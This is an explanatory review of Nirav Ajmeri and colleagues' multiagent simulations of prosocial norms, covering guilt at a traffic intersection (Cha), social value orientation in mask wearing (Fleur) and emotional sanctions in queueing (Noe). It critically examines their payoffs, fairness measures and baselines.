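# Nirav Ajmeri's work on prosocial norms and social value orientation in societies of artificial agents

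## Norms, social dilemmas and caring about others: the background

Nirav Ajmeri is a senior lecturer in artificial intelligence at the University of Bristol who works on societies of agents. An agent, in this field, is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, here in a simulation with other agents. Ajmeri wrote his doctoral dissertation at North Carolina State University under Munindar Singh, after five years in industrial research in India, and Singh is still a co-author. One strand of his work concerns prosocial behaviour, which means acting to benefit others even at some cost to oneself. Four simulated societies belong to it, each with a different first author:

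- Cha, cars at a road intersection. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, released a first version; the final one dates from 2022.
- Fleur, mask wearing in a pandemic, which Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh simulated in *Fleur* (2022).
- Svoie, a trading game with coloured chips, which Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri ran in *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023).
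- RAWL·E, berry harvesting. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, wrote it up for the 2025 AAAI conference.

### Where norms come from

A norm is a shared expectation in a society of agents about what to do or not do in a given situation. Members can break a norm, which distinguishes it from a physical constraint such as a concrete barrier across a road. A stop sign supports a norm because drivers could ignore it but mostly don't. Sanctions, which are positive or negative reactions to behaviour, help maintain norms. Woodgate and colleagues include sanctions that an agent directs at itself, much as a person feels bad after jumping a queue.

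A designer can work out good norms for a society in advance, or a central authority can watch the agents and issue norms as it goes. In norm emergence, a norm instead arises from the agents' own interactions. Sen and Airiau proposed a simple model of this process in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007). Each agent repeatedly plays the same small game with different members of the population and learns from the results. Sen and Airiau focused mainly on games where several combinations of actions are equally good, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, so the whole population needs to settle on the same one.

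Researchers decide by convention when a norm counts as having emerged. Woodgate and colleagues require 90% of the population to behave the same way, while Mashayekhi and colleagues wait until the values their agents have learned stop changing.

The case for emergence is largely practical. Mashayekhi and colleagues argue that a central rule-maker has to know what is happening everywhere, and that if it breaks down, the whole system fails. Fixed rules also stop working well when the traffic changes. But nobody has vetted an emergent norm, and Woodgate and colleagues point out that self-interested agents can settle on one that exploits some of them. An agent that learns norms by watching others also makes the mistake philosophers call deriving an *ought* from an *is*, and will pick up bad norms along with good ones.

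### Two cars at a crossing

Two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, one heading north and one heading east. Each can go or stop. In the payoffs that Mashayekhi and colleagues use, a car that goes while the other stops earns 5, and if both go, they collide and lose 6 each. A car that has just arrived loses nothing by stopping, but the loss grows the longer a car has waited.

Each car does best when it goes and the other stops, but if both go, they end up worse off than if both had stopped. This is a social dilemma in the loose sense that what is best for each agent conflicts with what is good for the group. Without a norm, suppose each car goes some fraction of the time. If the other car goes with probability *p*, going earns 5 − 11*p* on average and stopping earns 0, so when *p* is 5/11 for both cars, neither can gain by changing how often it goes. At that rate, about one meeting in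 five ends in a crash, and each car averages zero, the same as if neither ever moved. A norm such as "north–south goes, east–west stops" prevents the crashes and earns the two cars a total of 5 at every meeting.

But the same side gets all of the 5. With heavy traffic from the south, the eastbound car may wait arbitrarily long. Taking turns would give each side 2.5 on average, but a selfish car that already has the right of way has no reason to yield.

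Some researchers use the term "social dilemma" more strictly. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, study dilemmas in which selfishness always brings a higher reward in the short run, although everyone would prefer that all cooperate. At the crossing, by contrast, a car does better to stop if the other car is going to go regardless (0 against −6). Game theorists call this kind of game chicken. Once every car expects north–south to go, no eastbound car gains by breaking the norm, so even perfectly selfish agents will keep it. Selfish agents can therefore avoid crashes, but dealing with the waiting requires some concern for others.

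### Learning from reward

In three of the four systems the agents find their behaviour by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward, a number that scores each action after the fact. An agent keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation and nudges it after every try. Cha's rule is about as simple as such rules get:

$$\text{new value} = (1-\alpha)\times \text{old value} + \alpha \times \text{reward}$$

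Here α, which Cha sets at 0.2, is the share of the new estimate that comes from the latest reward. If a car starts with a value of 0 for going and then crashes, that value falls to 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Stopping still has a value of 0, so a car that always took the action with the higher value would never go again, even if the cars on the other road had meanwhile learned to stop. Learners therefore explore by occasionally picking an action at random. If the car happens to go and gets through, the value of going rises to 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 5 = 0.04, which is just above the value of stopping, so the car prefers to go again.

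Fleur's version, Q-learning, also adds the likely value of the next situation, and in RAWL·E a neural network estimates the values. Svoie is the exception, since its agents follow fixed decision rules and learn no values.

### Putting other agents into the reward

This kind of learner pursues whatever its reward measures. A designer can make it care about others by adding a term for them to the reward, a technique called reward shaping. "Care" is shorthand here. Mashayekhi and colleagues call their agents' guilt a convenient metaphor and disclaim any psychological realism. The designer still has to choose which term to add, and for this choice the four systems draw on three quite different traditions.

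Social psychology supplies social value orientation, or SVO: how much weight an agent gives to its own outcome and to others' outcomes. In 1973 Griesinger and Livingston drew it as a ring. Put your own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical one, and an orientation becomes a direction in that plane, an angle θ. Tzeng and colleagues turn the angle into a reward for agent *i*:

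$$\text{reward}_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own payoff and $\bar r_{-i}$ the mean payoff of the others it interacts with. They pick out four angles. At 90° the agent is altruistic and its own payoff has no weight. At 45° it is prosocial, with a weight of about 0.71 on both sides. At 0° it is selfish (Fleur's own word is "individualistic"). At −45° it is competitive, with 0.71 on its own payoff and −0.71 on everybody else's, so that another agent's loss is worth as much to it as its own gain.

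Real people fall between these points. In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) argue that the scale is continuous. When they sorted 56 people recruited at a European university into the usual categories, about 59% were prosocial and 35% individualistic. In a second study, with 100 people, the angle only modestly predicted who would cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma (a correlation of 0.24). They also object that the label "prosocial" combines people who want the largest joint total with people who dislike unequal shares.

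At 45°, the formula above rewards an agent equally for its own points and another agent's, so the agent prefers a larger total but is indifferent to how the points are divided. McKee and colleagues, from whom Fleur takes the idea of a reward angle, use the angle as a target instead. Their agents lose more reward the further the actual split is from the one the angle prescribes, so a target of 45° favours equal shares.

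Dislike of unequal outcomes has its own theory in economics, inequity aversion, which Fehr and Schmidt set out in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (1999). For two players with payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, player *i*'s utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

The α term, which is unrelated to the learning rate, is the pain of being behind, or envy. The β term is the discomfort of being ahead, which Mashayekhi and colleagues call guilt. With more than two players, *i* compares itself with each of the others and averages the results. Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. At β = 1, the player would throw away a dollar just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible.

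Much of the evidence for envy comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer. In experiments, most offers are between 40% and 50% of the sum, almost none are below 20%, and responders often reject the low ones. The formula accounts for these rejections, since a responder with α = 1 refuses anything under a third of the sum. Fehr and Schmidt also show that the mix of players and the rules of the game matter as much as any player's character. In some games a single selfish player can make a whole group of fair-minded players behave selfishly, and in others a few fair-minded players give the selfish majority a reason to contribute.

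From political philosophy comes maximin, John Rawls's rule of making the worst-off member as well off as possible. Of the options available, take the one whose lowest payoff is highest:

$$\text{choose the option that maximises } \min(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Only the lowest payoff counts in the calculation. Rawls was thinking about how to design a just society, but RAWL·E applies his idea to a quite different problem, an individual agent's choice of its next action.

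The three approaches sound similar but can lead to different choices. Suppose one of two agents decides whether to divide points between them unequally, 10 and 2, or equally, 5 and 5. The table shows its choice under each approach when it would get the 10 and when it would get the 2, with the value of the unequal split listed first.

| Rule of the deciding agent | It would get the 10 | It would get the 2 |
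|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (90°) | equal (2 against 5) | unequal (10 against 5) |
| Prosocial (45°) | unequal (8.5 against 7.1) | unequal (8.5 against 7.1) |
| Selfish (0°) | unequal (10 against 5) | equal (2 against 5) |
| Competitive (−45°) | unequal (5.7 against 0) | equal (−5.7 against 0) |
| Inequity-averse (α = 1, β = 0.5) | unequal (6 against 5) | equal (−6 against 5) |
| Maximin | equal (2 against 5) | equal (2 against 5) |

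The prosocial agent chooses the unequal split whether it gets the 10 or the 2, because the total is 12 points rather than 10. The maximin agent chooses the equal split in both positions. The inequity-averse agent's choice depends on its position. When it is ahead, its utility is $(1-\beta)x_i + \beta x_j$, a weighted sum of the two payoffs, as in SVO. At β = 0.5 it ranks options as a 45° agent would, and it gives up the 10 only if its guilt parameter β exceeds 0.625. When it is behind, its utility is $(1+\alpha)x_i - \alpha x_j$, which puts a negative weight on the other's payoff, as a competitive agent does.

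If the 2 becomes a 6, both agents gain from the unequal split, and maximin switches to it. An inequity-averse agent with α = 1 who would get the smaller share still refuses, which leaves both worse off. Envy therefore seems to be a drawback in cooperative agents, and Cha uses only the guilt term.

### The ethics of an agent and the ethics of a system

Ajmeri and his co-authors distinguish micro ethics, which concerns how an individual agent acts in light of the norms around it, from macro ethics, which concerns what norms govern the system and whether they are fair. They keep the two separate, since a society of kind agents is not necessarily a fair one. The distinction goes back to Chopra and Singh, who argued in 2018 for looking at ethics from the standpoint of the whole "sociotechnical system", meaning people and organisations together with their software. In *New Foundations of Ethical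 Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) used this distinction to criticise their field, writing that research on AI ethics is mostly about single agents, such as a biased algorithm or a self-driving car facing a trolley problem, and largely omits the society around them. Cha involves both levels, with guilt in each agent and maximin as the standard for judging the society.

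An experiment by McKee and colleagues shows how much the two levels can differ. In one of their games, groups of five agents harvest apples that grow back only if some are left on the trees. Populations made up entirely of altruists collected 1,553 points per group on average, against 588 for entirely selfish ones. Yet the altruists' rewards went disproportionately to a small minority, and their societies scored lower on equality than most other populations. Inspecting the agents one by one would not have revealed this inequality, because each was devoted to the others' good.

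Judging a society therefore requires statistics about the whole population. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everybody has the same, towards 1, when one member has everything. For the 10-and-2 split it is 0.33. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures spread. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, an effect size above 0.8 is large. Cohen wrote that rule for the behavioural sciences, where people vary a lot. Simulated agents that all run the same program can vary very little, so a modest difference between groups can produce a very large effect size.

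## Cars at an intersection: how guilt changes a learned right of way (Cha, 2022)

Cha extends the two-car crossing to a full intersection. Cars arrive from four directions on a grid of 72 cells, move one cell per tick (the simulation's unit of time) and go straight or turn at random. Collisions can happen only in the eight cells in the middle that the roads share. A car about to enter these cells sees only three cells, one to its left, one in front and one to its right. Each car leaves after about 20 ticks, so the population keeps changing, whereas in much of the earlier research on norm emergence the same agents meet repeatedly.

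### From "may go" to "must go"

Every car runs the same loop:

1. It checks whether it and another car are about to enter the same cell. The designer supplies this test.
2. If it has no norm for what it sees, it creates a neutral one, such as "with an eastbound car on the left, this car may go".
3. It goes or stops. Usually it follows its norm, but with probability $e^{-0.05m}$ it picks at random, where *m* counts how often the situation has come up before. That makes the choice random about half the time after 14 meetings and 1% of the time after 92.
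4. It observes what the other car did, collects its payoff and updates the value of its own action, giving the latest reward a weight of 0.2.
5. It passes its values on to newcomers travelling in the same direction.

The payoffs for one car are those of the two-car crossing:

| | The other car goes | The other car stops |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −6 | 5 |
| This car stops | *u* | *u* |

The payoff for stopping depends on *d*, the number of ticks the car has already waited:

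$$u = \max(-d^{1.1},\,-6)$$

The penalty for stopping is therefore 1 after one tick and about 4.6 after four. It is capped at 6, so a car that has waited six ticks loses as much by stopping again as by crashing. Mashayekhi and colleagues chose the exponent 1.1 "somewhat arbitrarily", saying that it affects only how fast the norms settle.

Suppose a southbound car goes and an eastbound car stops for it. The southbound car's value for going rises from 0 to 1, then to 1.8 and 2.44 over the next two such meetings, and keeps climbing towards 5. An eastbound car that goes and crashes gets a value of −1.2 for going, while one that stops and waits one tick gets −0.2 for stopping. Eastbound cars therefore come to prefer stopping, and the more reliably they stop, the more reliably southbound cars get the reward of 5. Each norm hardens towards the action with the higher value, so "may go" becomes "must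 go" for southbound cars and "must not go" for eastbound cars.

The norms take about 25,000 ticks to settle, more than a thousand times as long as one crossing, so no single car is present for the whole process. The norms persist only because departing cars pass on what they have learned.

### Which road wins

When traffic is equal on both roads, neither direction has an advantage. Over 1,000 runs, north–south cars gained the right of way 508 times and east–west cars 492 times, about what chance would give. Random exploration early in learning determines which direction gains it.

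When north–south traffic was 30% heavier, the busier road got the right of way every time. Mashayekhi and colleagues consider this efficient because stopping the busier road would cause more delay on average. It seems to happen because cars on a crowded road wait longer, which lowers their payoff for stopping and gives them more reason to learn to go.

When Mashayekhi and colleagues reversed the traffic after tick 44,000, the right of way switched to the east–west cars by about tick 50,000. They suggest that cars relearn in 6,000 ticks what first took 25,000 because they already have some notion of norms. Longer east–west queues probably matter too. Cars do almost no random exploration by then, but as those queues grow, the value of stopping there falls until going has the higher value. The exact speed is less certain, because Mashayekhi's 2016 doctoral dissertation, *Regulation of Open Normative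 Multiagent Systems*, which first described Cha, reported a similar reversal that took about 10,000 ticks.

The cars learn all this by crashing, and collisions fall sharply only after about 20,000 ticks. Real vehicles would therefore have to do this part of their learning in a simulator.

### The guilt rule

Mashayekhi and colleagues add guilt to shorten the long waits that the learned norm can cause on the quieter road. They switch it on at tick 40,000, after the norms have converged, because otherwise the system might never settle. Take *i* as the driver with the right of way and *j* as the car that has to stop:

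$$\text{guilt}_i = -\beta \times \max(\text{cost}_j - \text{cost}_i - c,\; 0)$$

This is the guilt half of Fehr and Schmidt's formula with a threshold added. The parameter β, set at 0.5, controls how strongly the driver reacts, and *c*, set at 4, is the gap in costs that the driver tolerates before reacting. Treating guilt as a cost also has a precedent in game theory. Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) modelled guilt in relation to norms of fairness, and Cha draws on an earlier version of that work.

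For a driver that has not waited at all, the rule gives these values:

| Ticks the other car has waited | Its cost | The driver's guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.59 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 5.87 | −0.94 |
| 6 or more | 6 | −1.00 |

The table uses positive costs, but costs in the published formulas are negative because the paper defines a car's cost as its payoff for stopping. Under these formulas, a car that has waited five ticks has a cost of −5.87, the bracket comes to −9.87, and the driver's guilt is zero. Guilt would arise only in a driver that had waited much longer than the other car, the opposite of what the authors describe. The dissertation has the same error, which is probably in the write-up and not in the program, since the simulated cars did learn to yield.

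When a driver first feels guilt, it still goes, but it subtracts the guilt from its value for going. Guilt is not scaled by 0.2 as ordinary rewards are, so it accumulates. If going starts at 5 and stopping at 0, the two values become equal after about five encounters with cars that have waited six ticks, six encounters with cars that have waited five, or 17 with cars that have waited four. Once going has the lower value, the driver gives way to any car whose cost exceeds its own by more than 4, and otherwise keeps its right of way. This change took about 11,000 ticks in the simulation, perhaps because 99% of cars wait three ticks or less.

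Once the value of going has fallen, nothing in the algorithm raises it again. So β determines how soon drivers start to yield, but any positive β eventually leads to the same behaviour, in effect a fixed rule that drivers go unless the other car's cost exceeds their own by more than 4. The designer's choice of *c*, rather than β, has the lasting effect.

### Did guilt make the crossing fairer?

To test this, Mashayekhi and colleagues compared Cha with a version without guilt, again with 30% more traffic north–south. Their counts of the cars that waited longest are:

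| Wait | Cars without guilt | Cars with guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ticks | 1,917 | 2,117 |
| 5 ticks | 948 | 973 |
| 6 ticks | 650 | 425 |
| Total | 3,515 | 3,515 |

Guilt cut the number of six-tick waits by 225, or 35%, but the total number of long waits (four ticks or more) stayed exactly the same. Most of the drop was offset by an increase in four-tick waits.

Mashayekhi and colleagues conclude that Cha promotes Rawls's maximin. Strictly, it doesn't, because the longest wait was six ticks both with and without guilt. The society with guilt would rank higher under leximin, a refinement that breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off, and so on. The paper's working definition of a fair society is looser still, requiring that no agent go without the resource for long periods. It is hard to say how much guilt contributes to fairness in this sense, because even without guilt no car waited more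 than six ticks.

The parameters may explain why the longest waits remained. No cost exceeds 6 and the guilt threshold is 4, so a driver whose own cost is above 2 cannot feel guilt towards anyone. A driver passes that level after two ticks of waiting, when its cost is 2.14. A car that has waited six ticks can therefore still meet drivers that will not give way.

Some other measures improved slightly. Kurtosis, which is higher when a few cars wait far longer than the rest, fell from 4.99 to 4.55. The Gini coefficient among the slowest 1% of cars fell from 0.19 to 0.17. Among the slowest 0.1% it rose from zero to 0.11. The authors explain that without guilt all these cars waited six ticks, so their waits were perfectly equal, while with guilt some waited only five. The Gini coefficient can therefore rise when some cars wait less and none wait longer. The size of the rise is puzzling, though,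 because a group whose members all wait five or six ticks cannot have a Gini coefficient above 0.05.

Overall, guilt had a real but small effect on fairness, in a simulation where few cars waited long to begin with.

### Why Cha is faster

Cha's largest reported gain is in speed. Mean travel time was 19.98 ticks under Cha, 22.65 under an earlier system called Silk, and 24.53 under actuated traffic lights, which use sensors to keep a light green as long as cars keep coming. Cha therefore cut travel time by 12% compared with Silk and 19% compared with the lights. Most of each trip is unavoidable driving, since an unobstructed trip takes 19 ticks. Cha cut the delay beyond those 19 ticks by 73% compared with Silk and 82% compared with the lights.

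This comparison does not include Cha without guilt, so it does not support the caption's claim that "The benefits of the prosocial approach are clear." The effect of guilt can be estimated from the delay counts. Among the cars that waited four ticks or more, guilt saved 425 ticks in all (the match with the 425 cars in the table is a coincidence). Those cars were at most 1% of the traffic, so there were at least 350,000 cars, and the saving comes to about 0.001 ticks per car. Cha's lead over Silk is 2.67 ticks, about two thousand times as much.

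We can therefore infer fairly safely that the learned right of way explains nearly all of the speed gain and guilt almost none. The travel-time figures come from stops per tick and the other counts from waits per car, so the two scales don't match exactly, but no plausible conversion would account for a gap of that size. The 425 ticks may even overstate the benefit, because they leave out drivers who lengthened a short wait by yielding. The dissertation supports this inference, since Mashayekhi found there that fairness did not substantially change the average delay and that Cha beat the traffic lights with or without it.

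A further problem with the comparison is that fairness in *Silk* (Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues, 2016) comes from a central program, not from the drivers. The program monitors the crossing and recommends norms, and each car learns whether to accept them. The program also issues laws, which cars cannot break, to prevent collisions. When a car has waited five ticks, the program holds back the conflicting traffic for one tick to let it through.

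Silk can handle only fixed payoffs, so for the comparison the researchers gave it Cha's payoffs but set the payoff for stopping to zero, however long a car had waited. Silk's cars therefore lack the penalty for waiting that, in Cha, seems to give the busier road the right of way. Some of the 2.67-tick difference may come from this handicap rather than from the advantage of doing without a central program. Testing a version of Cha with the same zero payoff would have settled the question.

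The lead over the traffic lights does not have this flaw, but lights are a weak baseline for cars that can communicate with one another. The dissertation describes a scheme by Dresner and Stone in which self-driving cars reserve a time and place in the intersection before they arrive. This scheme would be a harder baseline to beat, but neither the dissertation nor the 2022 paper tests against it.

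Silk's original tests hint that fairness need not slow traffic down. On a somewhat different crossing, mean travel time was 24.65 ticks with the central program's interventions and 25.70 without them.

### Can a car know what another car's wait costs?

To apply the guilt rule, a car must know the other car's cost, which it cannot learn from its own experience. Mashayekhi and colleagues assume that cars know it. They argue that people, too, need to be aware of someone's condition before they can act prosocially, and are good enough at judging what others value. For artificial agents, they write, the designer must build this information in or the agents must communicate it. They also assume that cars share their experience truthfully, and do not address false information.

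A car that had just arrived could gain by lying. If it reported the maximum cost of 6, any driver that had learned to yield and had waited no more than one tick would let it through. This seems manageable at an intersection, because a roadside camera could check how long the car had waited. But Mashayekhi and colleagues also propose Cha for online communities and shared vans, where one passenger might adjust a trip because another has a dialysis appointment. A camera cannot show how much a delay matters to that passenger, so the assumption that agents report honestly matters much more there.

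One way around it is for an agent to estimate other agents' rewards from its own. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. The agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies the same prediction to the others' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

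Using estimated rewards worked surprisingly well. In a game called Escape Room, some agents must lose 1 point to pull a lever so that others can leave and earn 10. Ordinary self-interested learners never pull it. Two versions of the new method reached the best possible group score, as did agents that saw the true rewards. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river for no reward, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with the true rewards, and the worst-off agent's return more than doubled. This was partly because the agents also estimated each other's future rewards. An agent that compares only past rewards treats a cleaner as badly off, even when apples are about to grow for it.

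Cha's cars meet one condition for this method because they all have the same payoffs. A driver that knows its own payoff for a five-tick wait also knows another car's. But it also needs to know how long the other car has waited, which it cannot tell from the three cells it sees. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted their agents' view to part of the map, cooperation based on inequity aversion collapsed. They attribute this mainly to the estimate of future earnings, but removing that estimate only partly restored cooperation.

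Their results also support Cha's decision to leave out envy. In a third game, Commons Harvest, agents can fire a beam that costs the target 50 points. Inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or shot at one another, and ended with a group score of −1,935. Envy is fairly common in people. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) found that doubling one player's starting allocation in a trust experiment roughly halved prosocial behaviour, and attributed this largely to the other player's dislike of being behind. Cha models human guilt without human envy, which seems the right choice for a machine.

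Mashayekhi and colleagues set β, the strength of guilt, by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure such a weight in people. They used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a gamble, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and estimated how much more a partner's loss lowered people's happiness when they, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They then used the estimate, 1.118, as the weight of a guilt penalty for artificial agents playing a similar game. These agents took the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. The rate was 39.8% with a weight of 1 and 10.1% with no guilt.

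The match is less impressive than it looks. The standard error of the estimate is 7.39, more than six times the estimate (p = 0.44), so the data are compatible with no guilt. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result is not significant and treat the number as a starting assumption. The units also differ. The estimate is in points on a happiness scale, while the penalty multiplies a shortfall in payoffs, so the same number may not suit both. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once, so luck may account for some of the fit.

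For Cha, a better-measured β would change little anyway. The number worth measuring is *c*.

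## Societies with different value orientations: mask wearing and a trading game (Fleur, 2022, and Svoie, 2023)

All of Cha's cars follow the same guilt rule. The agents in Fleur and Svoie have different social value orientations, so the researchers can compare societies made up of different kinds of agent.

### Who wears a mask

Fleur's society has 40 agents, some healthy and some infected. In each episode the agents pair off, and each observes its partner's health and decides whether to wear a mask. The agents learn by Q-learning over 500,000 episodes, and Tzeng and colleagues then average the results of another 100.

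A healthy agent facing an infected partner gains 1 if it wears a mask and loses 1 if it doesn't, while the partner is unaffected. An infected agent facing a healthy partner gets nothing either way, but the partner gains 1 if the agent wears a mask and loses 1 if it doesn't. If both are infected, each agent that wears a mask adds 0.5 to both payoffs, and each that doesn't subtracts 0.5 from both. If both are healthy, masks make no difference.

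Preferences and sanctions add smaller amounts. About 40% of the agents like wearing masks, 40% dislike it and the rest don't mind. An agent that follows its preference earns 0.5. A masked agent also rewards a masked partner with 0.1 and penalizes an unmasked one by 0.1. Oddly, an unmasked agent also rewards an unmasked partner with 0.1, so the sanctions partly encourage agents to match their partners, whether or not that follows the norm.

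The SVO formula turns the health payoffs into incentives. When an infected agent meets a healthy one, masking gives the infected agent 0 and its partner 1, while not masking gives them 0 and −1. If the infected agent is prosocial, the formula yields 0.71 for masking and −0.71 for not masking, an advantage of 1.41 for masking. The table gives this advantage for every case, before preferences and sanctions are included.

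| Agent and partner | Altruistic | Prosocial | Selfish | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, partner healthy | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Healthy, partner infected | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Both infected | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Both healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish infected agent gains nothing from protecting its healthy partner, so it follows its own preference about masks. If it dislikes them, it gains 0.5 by going without one and leaves the partner 2 worse off. This is the only real social dilemma that selfish agents face in the game.

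### Did caring about others raise compliance?

Tzeng and colleagues trained four uniform societies and a mixed society, which had ten agents of each orientation. "Social experience" is their measure of the payoffs in a society. The last row is the plain average of the four uniform societies.

| Society | Wore a mask | Social experience | Unmet preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 70.25% | 0.566 | 32.3% |
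| Altruistic | 69.70% | 0.554 | 33.4% |
| Selfish | 65.10% | 0.470 | 26.9% |
| Mixed | 63.40% | 0.448 | 29.6% |
| Competitive | 54.08% | 0.221 | 28.9% |
| Average of the uniform four | 64.78% | 0.453 | 30.4% |

The prosocial society may have come first in compliance because its agents have a reason to mask whenever anyone is infected. A healthy altruist facing an infected partner is indifferent to masking, since the mask would protect only the altruist. But the prosocial society leads the altruistic one by only 0.55 points. The reported effect sizes imply that compliance varied by about 9.5 points from one episode to the next, so a difference this small over 100 episodes could easily be chance. The five-point lead over the selfish society is too large for that variation to explain. Still, Tzeng and colleagues don't mention repeating the training, so each result may depend on a single run.

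Health payoffs alone don't explain why altruists complied more than selfish agents, because they should lead both societies to wear equally many masks. When a healthy and an infected agent meet, the infected one has a health reason to wear a mask if both are altruists, and the healthy one does if both are selfish. The difference probably comes from the agents' preferences about wearing masks. If the formula gives an altruist's own payoffs no weight, an altruist that dislikes masks loses nothing by wearing one. The high share of unmet preferences among altruists fits this explanation. Tzeng's 2023 dissertation, *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence*, also describes the gains in compliance as depending on sacrificed preferences.

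For competitive agents, the payoffs predict a masking rate of roughly 50%, close to the 54% in the simulation. When an infected competitive agent meets a healthy one, only the healthy one masks. In all other meetings between competitive agents, health gives them no reason either way, and preferences split evenly.

### Compliance is not emergence

Tzeng and colleagues report "robust norm emergence", but the authorities in Fleur's scenario have already announced a mask rule and every agent knows the norm from the start, so the experiment mostly tests compliance. Even if we treat it as a test of emergence, no society came near the 90% that Woodgate and colleagues require. A higher rate would not always have been better, because two healthy agents without masks count as violators in the compliance figure although they harm nobody. The simulation also has no test of robustness comparable to Cha's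 reversal of the traffic.

Ness, another system in Tzeng's dissertation, comes closer to emergence. Its agents, again in a pandemic, learn from hints and explicit messages as well as sanctions. About 94% of them ended up vaccinated, although no rule required it.

The measure of social experience is also ambiguous. Tzeng and colleagues define it as the total payoff of the agents, but they do not specify whether this total uses the weighted rewards that the agents learn from. A Fleur agent's reward adds the payoffs of its own action, weighted by its orientation, to the effect of its partner's action and any sanctions. If the total uses these rewards, the same behaviour gets different scores in different societies. For example, when a healthy and an infected agent meet and both wear masks, their rewards, leaving out preferences and sanctions, add up to 2.41 if both are prosocial, 2 if both are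 altruistic or both are selfish, and 1 if both are competitive.

So a prosocial society could score a fifth more than a selfish one, and a competitive society half as much, without any agent behaving differently. The reported scores are 20% higher and 53% lower, a rough match because preferences and sanctions also affect them. This does not explain the altruists' 18% lead. Until someone recalculates the scores from unweighted payoffs, the compliance figures are better evidence because they measure only what the agents did.

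### Is a mixture of orientations good for a society?

Half the agents in the mixed society were altruistic or prosocial, yet it did no better than the selfish society. Tzeng and colleagues blame the competitive agents, and in the dissertation Tzeng also blames the selfish ones. The averages in the table support the first explanation more than the second. On all three measures, the mixed society is close to the average of the uniform societies, as if each agent behaved much as it would among agents of its own type. Without the competitive society, average compliance across the uniform societies would be 68.35%, and leaving out the selfish society as well would raise it only to about 70%.

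The payoffs explain why mixing had so little effect. Apart from the small sanctions, an agent's best choice depends on its partner's health and not on whether the partner wears a mask, so agents have hardly any reason to adapt to one another's choices.

McKee and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They compared mixed and uniform populations in the apple-harvesting game described earlier and in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. The median agent earned more in mixed populations, 27.8 against 15.8 in the harvesting game and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. In Cleanup, populations with value orientations spread around an average of 75° largely avoided the inequality found among pure altruists and collected an average of 1,939 points, against 564 for the altruists.

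These results don't contradict Fleur's, because the mixtures are so different. All of McKee and colleagues' agents had angles between 0° and 90°, clustered around an average, so none was competitive. In Fleur, a quarter of the agents in the mixed society are competitive and prefer their partners to do badly. That share is high by human standards. About 94% of the people Murphy and colleagues sorted into categories were prosocial or individualistic, which leaves few competitors.

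The evidence that mixing itself helps is also weaker than McKee and colleagues' medians suggest. They tested no uniform population at 75°, so the gain in Cleanup may come from having agents that are mostly, but not entirely, altruistic, rather than from mixing. They tested both uniform and mixed populations only at an average of 45°. The mixed populations collected 764 points against the uniform populations' 666 in the harvesting game, and 6 against 1 in Cleanup, but these differences are small compared with the variation between populations. A wider spread of angles helped slightly in the harvesting game when the average was high, but they found no clear effect in Cleanup.

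Mixed orientations may be more useful for training agents than for running a society. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) used the same reward formula as Fleur to produce agents with varied habits. They then trained a selfish agent against this group and tested it with new partners. In games resembling chicken, the game of the two cars at the crossing, the agent learned to adjust to its partner and coped better with unfamiliar ones. It did the same in stag hunt, where cooperation brings the highest reward but is risky if the partner backs out. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to respond to every partner in the same way and generalised poorly.

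### Emotions as sanctions

The idea behind Fleur's small sanctions, that agents react emotionally to one another's behaviour, comes from *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021). *Noe* simulates 400 agents who need food from a shop that serves eight at a time. An agent loses health at every step and dies if its health runs out. It can wait its turn or jump the queue, and agents who see it jump the queue respond with anger or disdain. A queue-jumper may also sanction itself by feeling shame or guilt.

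They compared four societies:

| Society | Kept the queueing norm | Deaths | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | (by design) | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| No sanctions | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Plain sanctions | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe (emotions) | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

The norm took hold after about 100 steps with emotions, but only after 1,500 with plain sanctions. Noe's agents ended up almost indistinguishable from agents that always obey.

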